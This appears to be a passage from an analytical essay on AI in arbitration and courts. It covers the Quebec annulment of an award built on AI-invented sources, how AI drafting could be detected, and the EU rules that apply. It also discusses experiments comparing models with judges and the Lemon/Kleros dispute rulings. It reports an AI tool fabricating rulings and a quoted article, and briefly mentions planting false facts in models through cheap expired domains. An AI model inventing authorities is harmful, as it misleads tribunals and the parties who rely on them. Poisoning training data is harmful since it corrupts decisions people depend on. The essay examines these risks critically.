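Quebec's short list of grounds for annulment, like the Model Law's, doesn't include a mistake by the arbitrator, so a court can't annul an award just because it is surprising or legally weak. Osman's argument about the three-year period failed because an arbitrator who gets the law wrong has still done the job the parties gave him. Sheehan also doubted that Jeanniot's result was wrong. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a contract that gave a builder 120 days to notify the owner of a claim.

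The use of AI isn't on the list of grounds either, and Sheehan agreed with Santé Québec about that. But the list does include failure to follow the agreed procedure. He reasoned that parties who choose a particular arbitrator are entitled to that person's decision, and that writing the reasons is part of deciding. People often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. An arbitrator must also keep his deliberations secret, so he can't discuss an undecided case with outsiders.

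The Quebec Superior Court concluded that an arbitrator can't hand over the drafting of his decision. He may use clerks, researchers and translators, as long as he remains responsible for the reasons. Sheehan applied the same limit to software.

A court can't annul an award over a trivial breach of procedure. It has to weigh how serious the breach was, how much it damaged the process and how far it affected the award. Since every source behind the reasoning was invented, Sheehan found that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and failed to review the result. He added that a party could reasonably believe that checking the sources would have made Jeanniot reconsider, so the breach had probably affected the outcome.

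This is the least convincing step in the judgment. If Jeanniot had checked his sources and found that they didn't exist, he could have cited the real ruling on the builder's 120 days instead and still dismissed the claim. But another arbitrator had reached a different conclusion on the same issue, so dismissal wasn't certain. Mayer Brown notes that an English court would ask whether the tribunal might well have decided differently, and could reject the challenge if the invented sources made no difference.

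Osman didn't win the C$1,225,000 it claimed. Sheehan ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days, and that arbitrator may also dismiss the claim as late, based on real case law. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026), a summary of 3 July, mentions no appeal, and neither do the other law firms' commentaries, but a party may have filed one.

### The arbitrator's version

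Jeanniot denies that he delegated anything. According to Mayer Brown, he told the trade publication Global Arbitration Review that he drafted the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he didn't check. In a comment under Droit-inc's *Hallucinations juridiques* (2026), a reader signing as Jeanniot says that he wrote the whole award alone and that a duty of reserve kept him from correcting the incomplete premises behind the court's analysis.

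If this is true, Jeanniot decided the case and the AI only supplied citations. The five false sources are consistent with both that account and full delegation, so Sheehan's inference goes somewhat further than his evidence. But the award also describes what each invented ruling decided and quotes a sentence from the invented article, so the tool probably wrote some of the text as well as the footnotes. That is hard to reconcile with Jeanniot writing every line alone.

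The annulment may be right even on Jeanniot's version, since he signed legal arguments whose sources he had never read. His fault would then be failing to check the arguments rather than failing to decide the case himself. The distinction matters for other arbitrators because one who lets a model decide and then verifies every citation has met a duty to check but still broken a rule against delegation.

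### How much help an arbitrator may take

Sheehan wrote that a court might not annul an award if the arbitrator used AI only minimally or on a less important issue. He also left open what should happen on a full appeal, where a judge can examine the decision itself and might uphold a correct one despite a flawed procedure.

Some uses of AI fall between polishing a sentence and handing over the case. Suppose an arbitrator reads the whole file, decides that the roofing contractor should win, and asks a model to write out the reasons. She then reads the draft closely and signs it. She made the decision, but she skipped writing the reasons, which is when people discover their mistakes, according to Sheehan. A court that followed him closely could annul her award, while one that cared mainly about who chose the winner might not. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator also drafts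 the reasons, but the parties have agreed to that.

Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration* compares five sets of professional guidelines, from bodies in London, New York, Vienna, Stockholm and Silicon Valley, and finds that all forbid arbitrators to delegate the decision. The guidelines are less helpful on where assistance ends. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' guideline, quoted in Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, advises against using AI even for legal research if the research could influence the decision. Taken literally, this would stop an arbitrator from using an AI search to find the ruling on the builder's 120 days, because a relevant precedent is bound to influence her decision. Sheehan had no objection to research with a reliable tool.

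### Proving delegation when the citations are real

If Jeanniot's tool had returned the genuine ruling instead of three invented ones, he could have dismissed Osman's claim in the same way, with no more checking, and Osman would have had nothing to show a court. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anybody could detect heavy reliance on AI without such obvious errors. The problem will grow as legal tools get better at citing real cases, because accurate citations remove the evidence of delegation but don't reduce how often arbitrators delegate.

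An American case gives examples of the remaining evidence. John LaPaglia, a consumer, lost an arbitration against Valve, which runs the online games shop Steam, and asked a federal court in California to annul the award. SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* and Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration* set out his allegations. The arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days after the last written arguments, over the Christmas holidays and before a trip he had planned. He had talked about using ChatGPT to write an article. The award mentioned facts that LaPaglia said were not in the record, including some about the games platform Roblox. ChatGPT, when asked, classified the award as probably AI-written.

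Most of this evidence is weak. A person can write 29 pages in 15 days, even at Christmas, since that is about two pages a day. Many people have used ChatGPT to write something, so having done so is little evidence that someone let it decide a lawsuit.

ChatGPT's assessment of whether AI wrote the award is very weak evidence. Suppose one award in 20 is AI-written, and a detector flags 90% of those but also 10% of the awards that people wrote. Out of 1,000 awards, it would flag 45 AI-written ones and 95 human ones, so only about a third of the flagged awards would be AI-written. That falls short even of the more-likely-than-not standard that Sheehan applied, and nobody has shown that ChatGPT is as accurate as this hypothetical detector. A detector also can't show whether the arbitrator had made up his mind before he asked for a draft.

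The facts from outside the record are much better evidence, partly because LaPaglia wouldn't need to prove where they came from. If an arbitrator relies on information the parties never saw, they had no chance to answer it, whether he found it himself or a model supplied it. Katten's *Fraud Proves To Be A Viable Ground* (2026) lists an award in another Valve case, *Valve Corp. v. Graber*, that a federal court in Washington state annulled in July 2026 because the arbitrator had used evidence he hadn't shared. Katten doesn't mention AI in connection with it. This argument would help a party whose arbitrator's model had searched the web, but not the roofing contractor, whose complaint is that the arbitrator overlooked an email in the file.

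No court has ruled on LaPaglia's claim about AI. A federal judge dismissed his petition on 9 December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) explains that the Federal Arbitration Act doesn't by itself give federal courts jurisdiction, and that the dispute was too small for the rule that admits cases between citizens of different states. That rule requires more than $75,000 to be at stake, so the buyer of the $1,000 website couldn't use it either and would have to try a state court. The dismissal is the last event listed on Law360's case page, *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation*.

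The best evidence would come from the arbitrator, who could show what he asked the model, when he asked it, and what he had written by then. But the secrecy of deliberations, which Sheehan gave as a reason not to consult a machine, also makes it hard to question an arbitrator about whether he did. Jeanniot's comment suggests that similar duties kept his account out of court.

A duty to disclose AI use would help more than any AI detector. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the American Arbitration Association's guidance requires arbitrators to tell the parties which tools they use, but Mondaq notes that the association's AI standards don't explain how a party would prove misuse or what the remedy would be. The parties could fill the gap by agreeing at the start, before they know who will lose, which tools the arbitrator may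 use and requiring her to keep a record of her prompts and drafts.

### Whether a model can be the arbitrator

Osman won its annulment because it had agreed to a human decision-maker. If the parties agree in advance that a model will decide, the same reasoning supports upholding the award, because they got the procedure they chose. Arbitration Matters expects there would be very little room to annul it.

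Some countries don't allow an AI to serve as an arbitrator. In France, Article 1450 of the Code of Civil Procedure reserves the role for natural persons, which excludes both companies and AI models. The article is one of the code's rules on domestic arbitration, so it is less certain to apply in international cases. Even in those cases, the law firm Mayer Brown thinks a French court could annul an award if an AI had in effect replaced the arbitrator, because the tribunal would have departed from its mandate.

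The Model Law doesn't expressly require an arbitrator to be human. Its drafters, who finished the original version in 1985, clearly had people in mind, since the duty to disclose conflicts falls on a "person" and the arbitrator has to sign the award. A company could sign on its AI model's behalf and disclose its own dealings with the parties, but it is debatable whether the model or the company would then be the arbitrator. If it's the company, the loser should be able to challenge the award over the company's interests, such as a large contract with the winner.

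A winner who needs to enforce a model's award abroad would rely on the New York Convention, which raises the same difficulty as a Kleros vote. A court would first have to accept that a decision with no human arbitrator is an award at all. If it did, the loser could still try several of the treaty's grounds for refusing enforcement:

- The tribunal or its procedure didn't match the parties' agreement. This is the treaty's equivalent of the ground that succeeded in Quebec. It fits a human arbitrator who secretly lets a model decide, but not a model that both sides chose. If the agreement is silent, the law of the place of arbitration applies, so a seat in France could be fatal.
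- The agreement was invalid. A consumer might argue that a line in the terms of service didn't amount to real consent to a machine.
- The loser couldn't present her case, for example because the system accepted only the first 20 pages of her 60-page file.
- Enforcement would violate public policy in the country where the winner wants the money. A court could hold that justice requires a human judge, though courts generally interpret this ground narrowly.

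A plain mistake by the model is no more a ground than one by a human arbitrator.

According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, most courts that apply the treaty's procedural ground look for a substantial defect, or for a link between the defect and the result. That link is hard to show when the defect is the use of a model, because the losing party would have to explain what a human arbitrator would have decided on the same file, and people also disagree on close cases.

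### What EU law adds

Arbitration law mostly protects the agreement between the parties. Public law can protect someone who agreed without thinking about it, and two European Union laws are relevant to the website dispute. Suppose the buyer lives in Lyon, and the escrow agreement names an online service whose language model rules in the seller's favor.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists as high-risk AI that helps judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts, as well as AI used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, which includes arbitration. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, limits the dispute-resolution category to proceedings with legal effects for the parties. It also states that a human must make the final decision. Recitals aren't binding on their own, though, and the Act regulates these systems without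 prohibiting them.

The company that supplies a high-risk system must assess its risks, make it keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. Under Article 86, if a decision based on such a system significantly affects the buyer, she can ask the service that used it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Osman would have found such an explanation useful. If the service answers honestly, the explanation would give a losing party some evidence of delegation even when every citation is real.

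She can't use any of this yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed them. They will now apply to the listed uses, including dispute resolution, from 2 December 2027.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Its Article 22 covers only significant decisions based solely on automated processing, so it was unlikely to help eBay's buyer over a $100 phone. A binding ruling that ends the website buyer's claim to $1,000 is more likely to qualify.

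But there are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person or that she has explicitly consented to, and the online service would presumably rely on one of them. It would then have to let her state her view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. The right to human intervention is the most valuable one for the buyer in either law, because it could lead somebody to open the checkout page and see it crash.

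A service may not be able to get around the word "solely" by paying someone to click "approve" on every ruling. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, a model's draft might count as the decision if the person who signs it almost always approves it. The buyer would still have to find out how often that happens.

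Article 22 has two other gaps. It protects only individuals, so a company that ordered the same website couldn't use it. Somebody also has to be responsible for the processing, which is simple if a company in Paris runs the model but much less so if anonymous participants around the world each run one and vote.

### When the contract has already paid

Annulment was a practical remedy for Osman because Santé Québec still had the money, so a new arbitrator could start again without anyone having to give anything back. In an escrow that pays as soon as the arbitrator rules, the seller would already have the $1,000, and annulling the ruling wouldn't bring it back.

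The EU's rules have the same problem. A human reviewer under the GDPR may agree that the checkout page is broken, and the buyer may learn from an explanation under the AI Act that the model never tested it. She then has a stronger case for getting her money back from the seller, but she still has to find and sue him. She might do better to claim against the company that runs the service, if there is one.

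The escrow could instead hold the money for a while after the ruling. Three months would match the Model Law's time limit for an annulment application, but few sellers would wait that long for $1,000. Two weeks would be enough for a human to look at the website again if the buyer objected. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the person overseeing them can override or reverse their output. That is hard to do if the contract pays within seconds of the ruling, so from December 2027 a service in the EU may have to delay payment.

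## AI judges in public courts: what states have tried and what experiments show

A state that let software decide court cases would need a stronger justification than a private arbitration service does, because the state picks the judge and the defendant has no say. People who go to arbitration have agreed to it, and they can refuse a clause that names a machine as the arbitrator. Estonia, the best-known supposed example of a state using software this way, has not done so.

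### The Estonian robot judge that never existed

In March 2019 Wired reported that Estonia's justice ministry had asked the country's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design a "robot judge" to help clear a backlog of small claims. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) spread the story. In the usual version, the software would rule on claims under €7,000 and the loser could appeal to a human judge.

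The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) calls the Wired article misleading and denies that the public sector ever had such a project or even the ambition. But a French article about a later experiment, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, still presents the robot judge as a project that Estonia launched in 2019.

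The ministry did plan to automate the order for payment, a simple procedure for collecting debts. A creditor asks the court to order payment, and the claim goes to ordinary proceedings only if the debtor objects. The law firm NJORD counts 45,566 of these applications in 2020, compared with 33,658 other civil matters. Court officials run the procedure, but software already tracks the deadlines and produces and sends all the documents, which need no signature.

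Full automation would therefore cover more than half of Estonia's civil cases but decide very few real disputes. The main danger is that a debtor never hears about the claim, as happened to some respondents at British Columbia's tribunal. The ministry says Estonian officials still check some things by hand, including debtors' addresses, and the address check is probably the one most worth keeping.

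### China, Brazil and the United States

In *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?*, Chesterman (2022) places China at the forefront of using AI in court, although China had some of the least developed rules on AI. Hangzhou opened an internet court in 2017, and Beijing and Guangzhou followed in 2018. Parties file claims, submit evidence and attend hearings online, mostly in disputes that began online, such as disputes over purchases or copyright. In China's wider "smart court" programme, software transcribes hearings, finds similar cases and drafts routine documents. Some courts also have software that warns a judge when a draft judgment departs from earlier rulings.

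In December 2022, China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, issued an opinion stating that AI may not replace judges, that its output is for reference only, and that judges remain responsible for their decisions. But judges who ignore a warning from the software may have to justify themselves to their superiors, while those who follow it probably won't. How often judges override the software would therefore be a better measure of their independence than the rule.

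Brazil has a different reason to automate, a litigation rate that Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2026) describe as among the highest in the world. They credit strong central governance for Brazil's lead in judicial AI. They compare Brazil, China and the United States in three areas: judges' core work, court management and dealings with the public. A mistake in judges' core work can decide a case, which is more serious than the delay a court management mistake might cause.

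American judges have taken up AI more informally. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner, mentions surveys in which most federal judges report some use of AI tools. One appeal judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He disclosed this, and the question didn't affect the result. Norton and Rapoport, a US bankruptcy judge and a law professor, warn that a judge who consults a model may rely on information the parties never had a chance to answer. John LaPaglia made a similar complaint about his arbitrator.

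### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested how a model would decide a whole case. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given the same appeal to 31 US federal judges, and law students had also decided it. The model had to affirm or reverse the lower court. It received the facts, the lawyers' arguments, and summaries of the statute and the earlier decisions.

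The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. If only the law mattered, the result should have depended on precedent and not on sympathy.

GPT-4o and the students mostly followed precedent, whereas sympathy influenced the judges much more than precedent did. Only about eight of the 31 judges decided each of the four versions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

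Tech.co's *Study* reports that GPT followed the law in over 90% of cases and the students in 85%, and that a sympathetic defendant swayed the judges "65% of the time". The last figure is hard to interpret because each judge decided only one version of the case, so nobody could observe how the same judge would have treated a less sympathetic defendant.

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. In one attempt they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another they explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It still followed precedent, and when it mentioned the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the AI model Claude wrote and Posner and Saran lightly edited, describes these attempts. Claude suggested in the summary that AI could be valuable where emotion might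 cloud human judgment, and Posner and Saran added in brackets that they doubted there were many such cases.

Posner and Saran concluded that GPT-4o was a worse judge than the professionals, although the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* summarises their study as finding it competent. In passages that Norton and Rapoport quote, Posner and Saran reasoned that GPT-4o decided much as students do, and that few people think students make better judges. They also argued that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result.

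Neither argument is very convincing here. Judges can be better than students at most of the job and still be worse at ignoring how likeable a defendant is. And it is hard to see why a war crimes conviction should depend on how likeable the defendant seems, even if departing from a rule can sometimes be wise.

Norton's description of her own work makes a better case for human judges, because she does two things that a model limited to affirming or reversing cannot. If the law compels a result she dislikes, she will "hold [her] nose and do it", but she may add a footnote urging the higher court to reconsider its approach. She also warns lawyers before the ruling that they may regret the result and should settle.

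### A car accident and two states' laws

In a follow-up called *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The original experiment, by Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann, asked 61 federal judges which state's law applied to a car accident. When two drivers from the same state collide in another, a Wyoming court applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a looser standard, the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both drivers live.

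The researchers varied the court, the place of the accident and which party seemed more sympathetic. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech article on the study, gives these results:

| Decision-maker | Chose the legally correct answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
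| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

The judges did about as well as random guessing. Posner and Saran don't take this as proof of carelessness, because a standard gives judges discretion, which they may use to avoid an unfair result. That could explain some of the answers under South Dakota's standard, where "correct" also depends on Klerman and Spamann's reading. It is a weaker explanation for the answers under Wyoming's rule, which only requires knowing where the accident happened. The University of Chicago Law School's account of the lecture also mentions factual and legal errors by the judges.

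In the second experiment, sympathy didn't explain the judges' answers either. According to Computertrends, neither they nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party. This weakens the general lesson from the war crimes case that experienced judges bend the law for people they sympathise with. These judges may have thought one state's law was fairer, or they may have got the law wrong.

The models' scores also make it hard to claim that AI in general follows the law strictly. GPT-4.1, released four months before GPT-5, did no better than chance. GPT-5's training data may have included the original experiment, and even if its perfect score is genuine, it covers only one legal question with two possible answers.

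### The Polish examination

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave language models a harder task, the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The chamber decides disputes over public contracts, such as a company's claim that a city wrongly rejected its bid. Its members must have passed a professional legal exam and worked in the field for at least five years.

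Candidates first answer 50 multiple-choice questions, then have two hours to write a judgment in a fictional case. Each part is worth 100 points, and an interview is worth another 30. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik took the first two parts in the 2025 recruitment round for 13 posts. In some of the tests, the models could search a collection of legal texts.

The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part. They invented material, cited the wrong provisions and argued poorly. Newer models have since replaced all three. GPT-4.1 was also one of the worst performers on the car accident question, while GPT-5 got every answer right, so the exam results are weak evidence of how a 2026 model would do on the Warsaw exam.

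Karp and colleagues also had language models grade the written judgments, and the grades often differed from those of the official examiners. When the team prepared with five past examinations, the models' results looked good enough to pass. A court that tested an AI judge by having another AI grade its judgments could gain the same false confidence.

The two Chicago experiments tested less of a judge's work than the examination did. They gave the model the relevant law and had it choose between two results. A member of the Polish chamber has to check formal requirements, such as whether the company appealed in time, find the relevant provisions and write a judgment that the losing side can challenge.

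### When the law or the facts are unclear

Judges are most needed for cases that could go either way, and models are less consistent on those. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reanalyses figures from the law professor Jonathan Choi, who put five contested legal questions to GPT-4.1 in 2,000 different wordings each. Rewording changed the verdict at most 3% of the time on two of the questions and 2 to 9% of the time on a third. On the other two, it changed the verdict 28 to 52% and 31 to 47% of the time.

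*Generative Gap Filling* points out that all five came from the most contested questions in appeal litigation, and that people disagree on them too. A typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points away from the average human answer, while GPT-4.1's was 19.7 points away and Claude Opus 4.1's was 22.9. But a litigant who loses because a clerk wrote "the seller failed to disclose" instead of "the seller did not mention" has a legitimate complaint, even if human judges would have been divided. A court could reword each case a hundred times and send it to a human judge if the verdict changed in more than a few versions. This would catch unstable verdicts, though it would miss a wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

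Some of those consistent answers may reflect politics. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025, since updated) asked models to vote in 1,749 US Supreme Court cases decided between 2006 and 2026, then used the votes to place the models and the justices on a single left–right scale. Every model was to the left of the moderate conservatives, Chief Justice Roberts and former Justice Kennedy. GPT 5.4 Mini was among the closest to the centre, and several small models were to the left of Ketanji Brown Jackson, the most liberal justice on the scale.

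This experiment is crude because the models saw only a short description of each case and could answer only with one side or "neither". The middle of the Supreme Court also isn't necessarily neutral. But a model that ignores a sympathetic defendant can still lean one way when the law doesn't settle the case, and the Chicago experiments wouldn't have detected this.

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a model writes arguments for both parties in cases from US, English and Irish courts, and a model acting as judge picks the winner. Including both sides' arguments brings the experiment closer to a trial, but the judge model again receives the facts as settled, along with a summary of the legal issue.

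Parties often disagree about the facts. Suppose the buyer of the $1,000 website says the checkout page crashed on the day of delivery, the seller says it worked, and neither kept a record. A human judge can't refuse to decide, so she applies the burden of proof, and whoever had to prove the point loses. Linna and Linna (2025) argue in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that a model could bypass this rule by choosing the likelier-sounding story. They add that giving the model more legal texts won't help it establish what happened on a particular day. They recommend starting with simple cases, where the technology can already save time.

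Vague legal terms may be less of an obstacle. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, finds that models can reproduce how ordinary people judge "reasonableness", which Linna and Linna list among the hard problems. He repeated three published studies with models in place of the participants, collecting nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Like people, the models rated hidden fees as more enforceable than fair. They were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters. Arbel suggests that judges consult the models as they would a dictionary and make the decision themselves.

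### The case for AI judges

In 2019, before any model could write a decent judgment, the American law professor Eugene Volokh made the best-known argument for AI judges. He proposed a competition in which experienced lawyers would read judgments by a program and by several human judges, without knowing who wrote which. If they found the program's judgments at least as persuasive as the average human judge's, he argued, society should be willing to let it decide cases, whether or not it understood anything.

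Volokh chose persuasiveness rather than correctness as the test because lawyers disagree about the right result in hard cases, and people already assess human judges largely by their written reasons. He also suggested trying the idea in arbitration first, which is roughly what the American Arbitration Association has done.

A persuasive text can still be wrong. Michel Jeanniot's award in Quebec looked plausible until the losing side checked its sources. Volokh's best reply to this objection is that expert readers can check sources too, and that a program caught inventing cases would lose the competition. The Polish examiners were such a panel, though they also graded for correctness, and all three models failed.

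A harder problem for Volokh is that the competition measures performance on cases that nobody has tailored to the program. Once a state appoints it, every well-funded litigant can test arguments on it thousands of times before filing. Someone might also tamper with its training data. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* quotes a panellist citing research in which spending as little as $60 on expired web domains could plant a false fact in a model. Planting a fact falls far short of buying a verdict, but the blind competition does not test for either.

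The more practical argument for AI judges is that they could reduce cost and delay. A year's wait can be as bad as losing for someone who needs a deposit back to pay rent, and software could write a judgment in minutes. How much time this would save depends on where cases get stuck. At British Columbia's tribunal, fewer than a quarter of closed disputes needed a final decision by a member. An AI judge could shorten the last stage of the disputes that did, but it wouldn't make an evasive respondent answer sooner.

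Human judges are also inconsistent, and their rulings can vary with things that should not matter. *Generative Gap Filling* cites a study in which the share of favourable parole rulings fell steadily during a session and recovered after the judges ate. Another study found that judges in Louisiana gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. Wills notes that the order of evidence can sway even professional judges.

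The parole study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases wasn't random, because prisoners without lawyers, who were less likely to get parole anyway, tended to come last before a break. The football result is harder to dismiss. A model doesn't follow football, but it may be swayed by the wording of a file in ways that look just as arbitrary. Which influence is worse depends on how often each changes a verdict, and so far judges and models have been compared on different cases, with mostly older models.

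### The case against

*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* argues that people are entitled to a decision made for the right reasons, whereas AI reaches its results through statistical correlations and causal inferences. This objection would apply even to a model that always picked the right winner. Posner raises a similar concern, that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision.

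The best reply also comes from Posner, who describes a gap between how human judges justify their decisions in public and how they actually make them. If the judges in the war crimes case ruled on sympathy, they would be unlikely to have written that in a judgment. A human judge's stated reasons can therefore be as unreliable as a model's. The objection still has some force because a human judge sometimes changes her mind while writing, as Justice Sheehan observed in Quebec, and it is uncertain whether anything comparable happens when a model drafts its reasons.

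Others defend a right to a human decision however well software decides. They argue that a person who loses her home should be able to put her case to someone who can understand what that loss means. But many people don't get this chance now. An Estonian debtor who fails to object receives a payment order that software produced and nobody signed. A right to have a human reconsider the case on request would protect such people at much lower cost than having a human decide every case, provided the human doesn't simply approve what the software decided. EU data protection law already grants this right in some situations.

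Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, two American law professors, argue that judges should be human because whoever judges should also be open to being judged. A judge who sends a man to prison knows that she could stand trial herself one day, and a machine never could. But judges often decide matters they'll never face. A judge who is a citizen can rule on asylum claims for thirty years without any risk of deportation. The legislators who appointed an AI judge would also have to live under its rulings, and they could remove it.

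Chesterman worries about that last step. He argues that for some questions, the answer matters less than how somebody reached it and whom the public can hold to account. The public can identify and criticise a judge who rules badly, but if a model rules badly, the government may blame the supplier, who may blame the data. Posner made the same point in his University of Chicago Law School lecture, arguing that if a close case comes down to a coin toss, a human should toss the coin, because people can then argue with the result.

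Finally, the law might stop developing. Courts change it partly because a judge refuses to follow an old precedent or complains about it in a footnote. GPT-4o followed precedent in the war crimes case even when Posner and Saran pushed it not to, and a court system full of such judges would give higher courts far fewer reasons to reconsider. *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* makes the more general point that a court system produces more than rulings and their justifications, so a program that matched a judge's rulings exactly could still change the system by replacing her.

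A state could address this by automating only the lower courts and keeping human judges on appeal. A model could also flag precedents that seem to produce bad results. But if software handled all the small cases, future appeal judges would have no trial experience. They would also learn about problems with the law mainly from litigants who could afford to appeal.

### Whether people find AI judges fair

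People may refuse to accept an AI judge's rulings even if the rulings are good. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested this in two experiments, published in 2022 as *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. Their American participants read about legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge and, on average, rated the proceedings before the human judge as fairer.

The gap in perceived fairness shrank when the AI judge gave the litigant a hearing and when people could understand how it had reached its decision. An AI judge that offered these things could seem about as fair as a human judge who didn't. Participants mostly doubted whether the machine would get the result right and consider the case thoroughly, and worried less about whether it would treat the litigant with respect. A good public record of accuracy might therefore do more to win people over than a friendly manner.

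These results fit Bridget McCormack's experience that parties to an arbitration care a great deal about feeling heard. They also suggest that people might rate a bad system as fairer if the court added a hearing that had no effect on the verdict. However, the participants were rating other people's cases, and someone who has just lost her own case to an AI judge may judge it more harshly.

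## The Lemon disputes: how the choice of model changes who wins

Anyone who sets up an AI judge has to pick a model, and that choice can decide who gets the money, though debates about AI judges tend to treat "the AI" as a single judge. Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean tested this in July 2026 with claims by customers of Lemon, an Argentine crypto exchange that sends some of its disputes to Kleros's randomly drawn jurors. They describe the results in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*. All three work for Kleros or help to govern it.

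### Ninety-nine claims and three models

A Lemon customer who finds an unfamiliar card payment first complains to customer service. If the staff reject the complaint and the customer disagrees, Lemon suggests going to Kleros. According to Kleros, Lemon promises to obey the ruling, while a customer who loses can still go to a small claims court. CriptoTendencias' *Lemon descentraliza la justicia en materia de consumo* reports that the scheme mainly covers unrecognised payments and claims of up to $100, and a decision takes 4 to 10 days.

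Ast and his co-authors took 99 claims from this scheme and gave them to language models, along with the decision rules the human jurors had received. The claims involved unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges. Each model had to rule for the customer or for Lemon, and no money depended on the answers.

| Model | Ruled for the customer | Ruled for Lemon |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
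| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

The article doesn't give the human jurors' total. It only states that Opus 4.7's 14 was closer to that total than ChatGPT's 3, so the jurors must have ruled for the customer at least nine times. Even an identical total wouldn't show that Opus 4.7 agreed with the jurors about individual customers, since they could have ruled for different ones.

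Both ChatGPT and Claude ruled for Lemon in the great majority of cases, so Ast and his co-authors exaggerate when they conclude that models can have "opposite leanings". But one model probably does favour customers more than the other. ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7 must have disagreed on between 11 and 17 claims. If the two were equally favourable to customers, chance would split those disagreements this unevenly no more than about 1.3% of the time.

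The low totals alone don't show bias. Lemon's staff have already had the chance to pay the obviously valid claims, so the ones that reach Kleros are probably weaker than average. Human arbitrators rarely side with crypto customers either. Stack & Story's *Crypto Customers Win 8% of Arbitration Cases That Reach a Ruling* (2026), a press release, counts 143 American cases decided on the merits, of which customers won 12. These were different disputes, mostly against Coinbase, and nine in ten of the cases filed never reached a decision. The comparison is therefore rough, but it makes a win rate of 3, 5 or 14% hard to call wrong without reading the claims.

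### Whether the new version's changes could be chance

Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8, gave the same ruling on 88 of the 99 claims (89%). That is only three more than the 85 on which a program that always ruled for Lemon would have matched Opus 4.7. The change of model mattered most to customers who had won. Of the 14 who won with Opus 4.7, ten lost with Opus 4.8, while only one customer went from losing to winning.

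A sign test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. Suppose the two versions were equally favourable to customers and differed only because language models don't always give the same answer. Each of the 11 changed rulings would then be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. Eleven tosses have 2¹¹, or 2,048, possible outcomes. All 11 changes favour Lemon in one of these outcomes, and exactly ten do in another 11. The chance of ten or more changes in Lemon's favour is therefore 12 in 2,048, or about 0.6%. Including equally uneven results in the customers' favour doubles this to about 1.2%.

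Random variation is therefore an unlikely explanation, even though Ast and his co-authors don't report running each version more than once. The sign test can't show which version was right, and one pair of versions isn't enough to conclude that updates generally favour companies.

### The $60 card charge

In one dispute, a customer challenged a payment of about $60 to an online payment processor, made with a Lemon card that had been dormant since 2022. Lemon produced no authentication evidence linking the customer to the payment. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong case of fraud that Lemon hadn't answered, and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defence was weak, but ruled that the customer still had to prove the claim. It reasoned that a payment to a legitimate processor pointed to a data breach at another company rather than a proven failure by Lemon.

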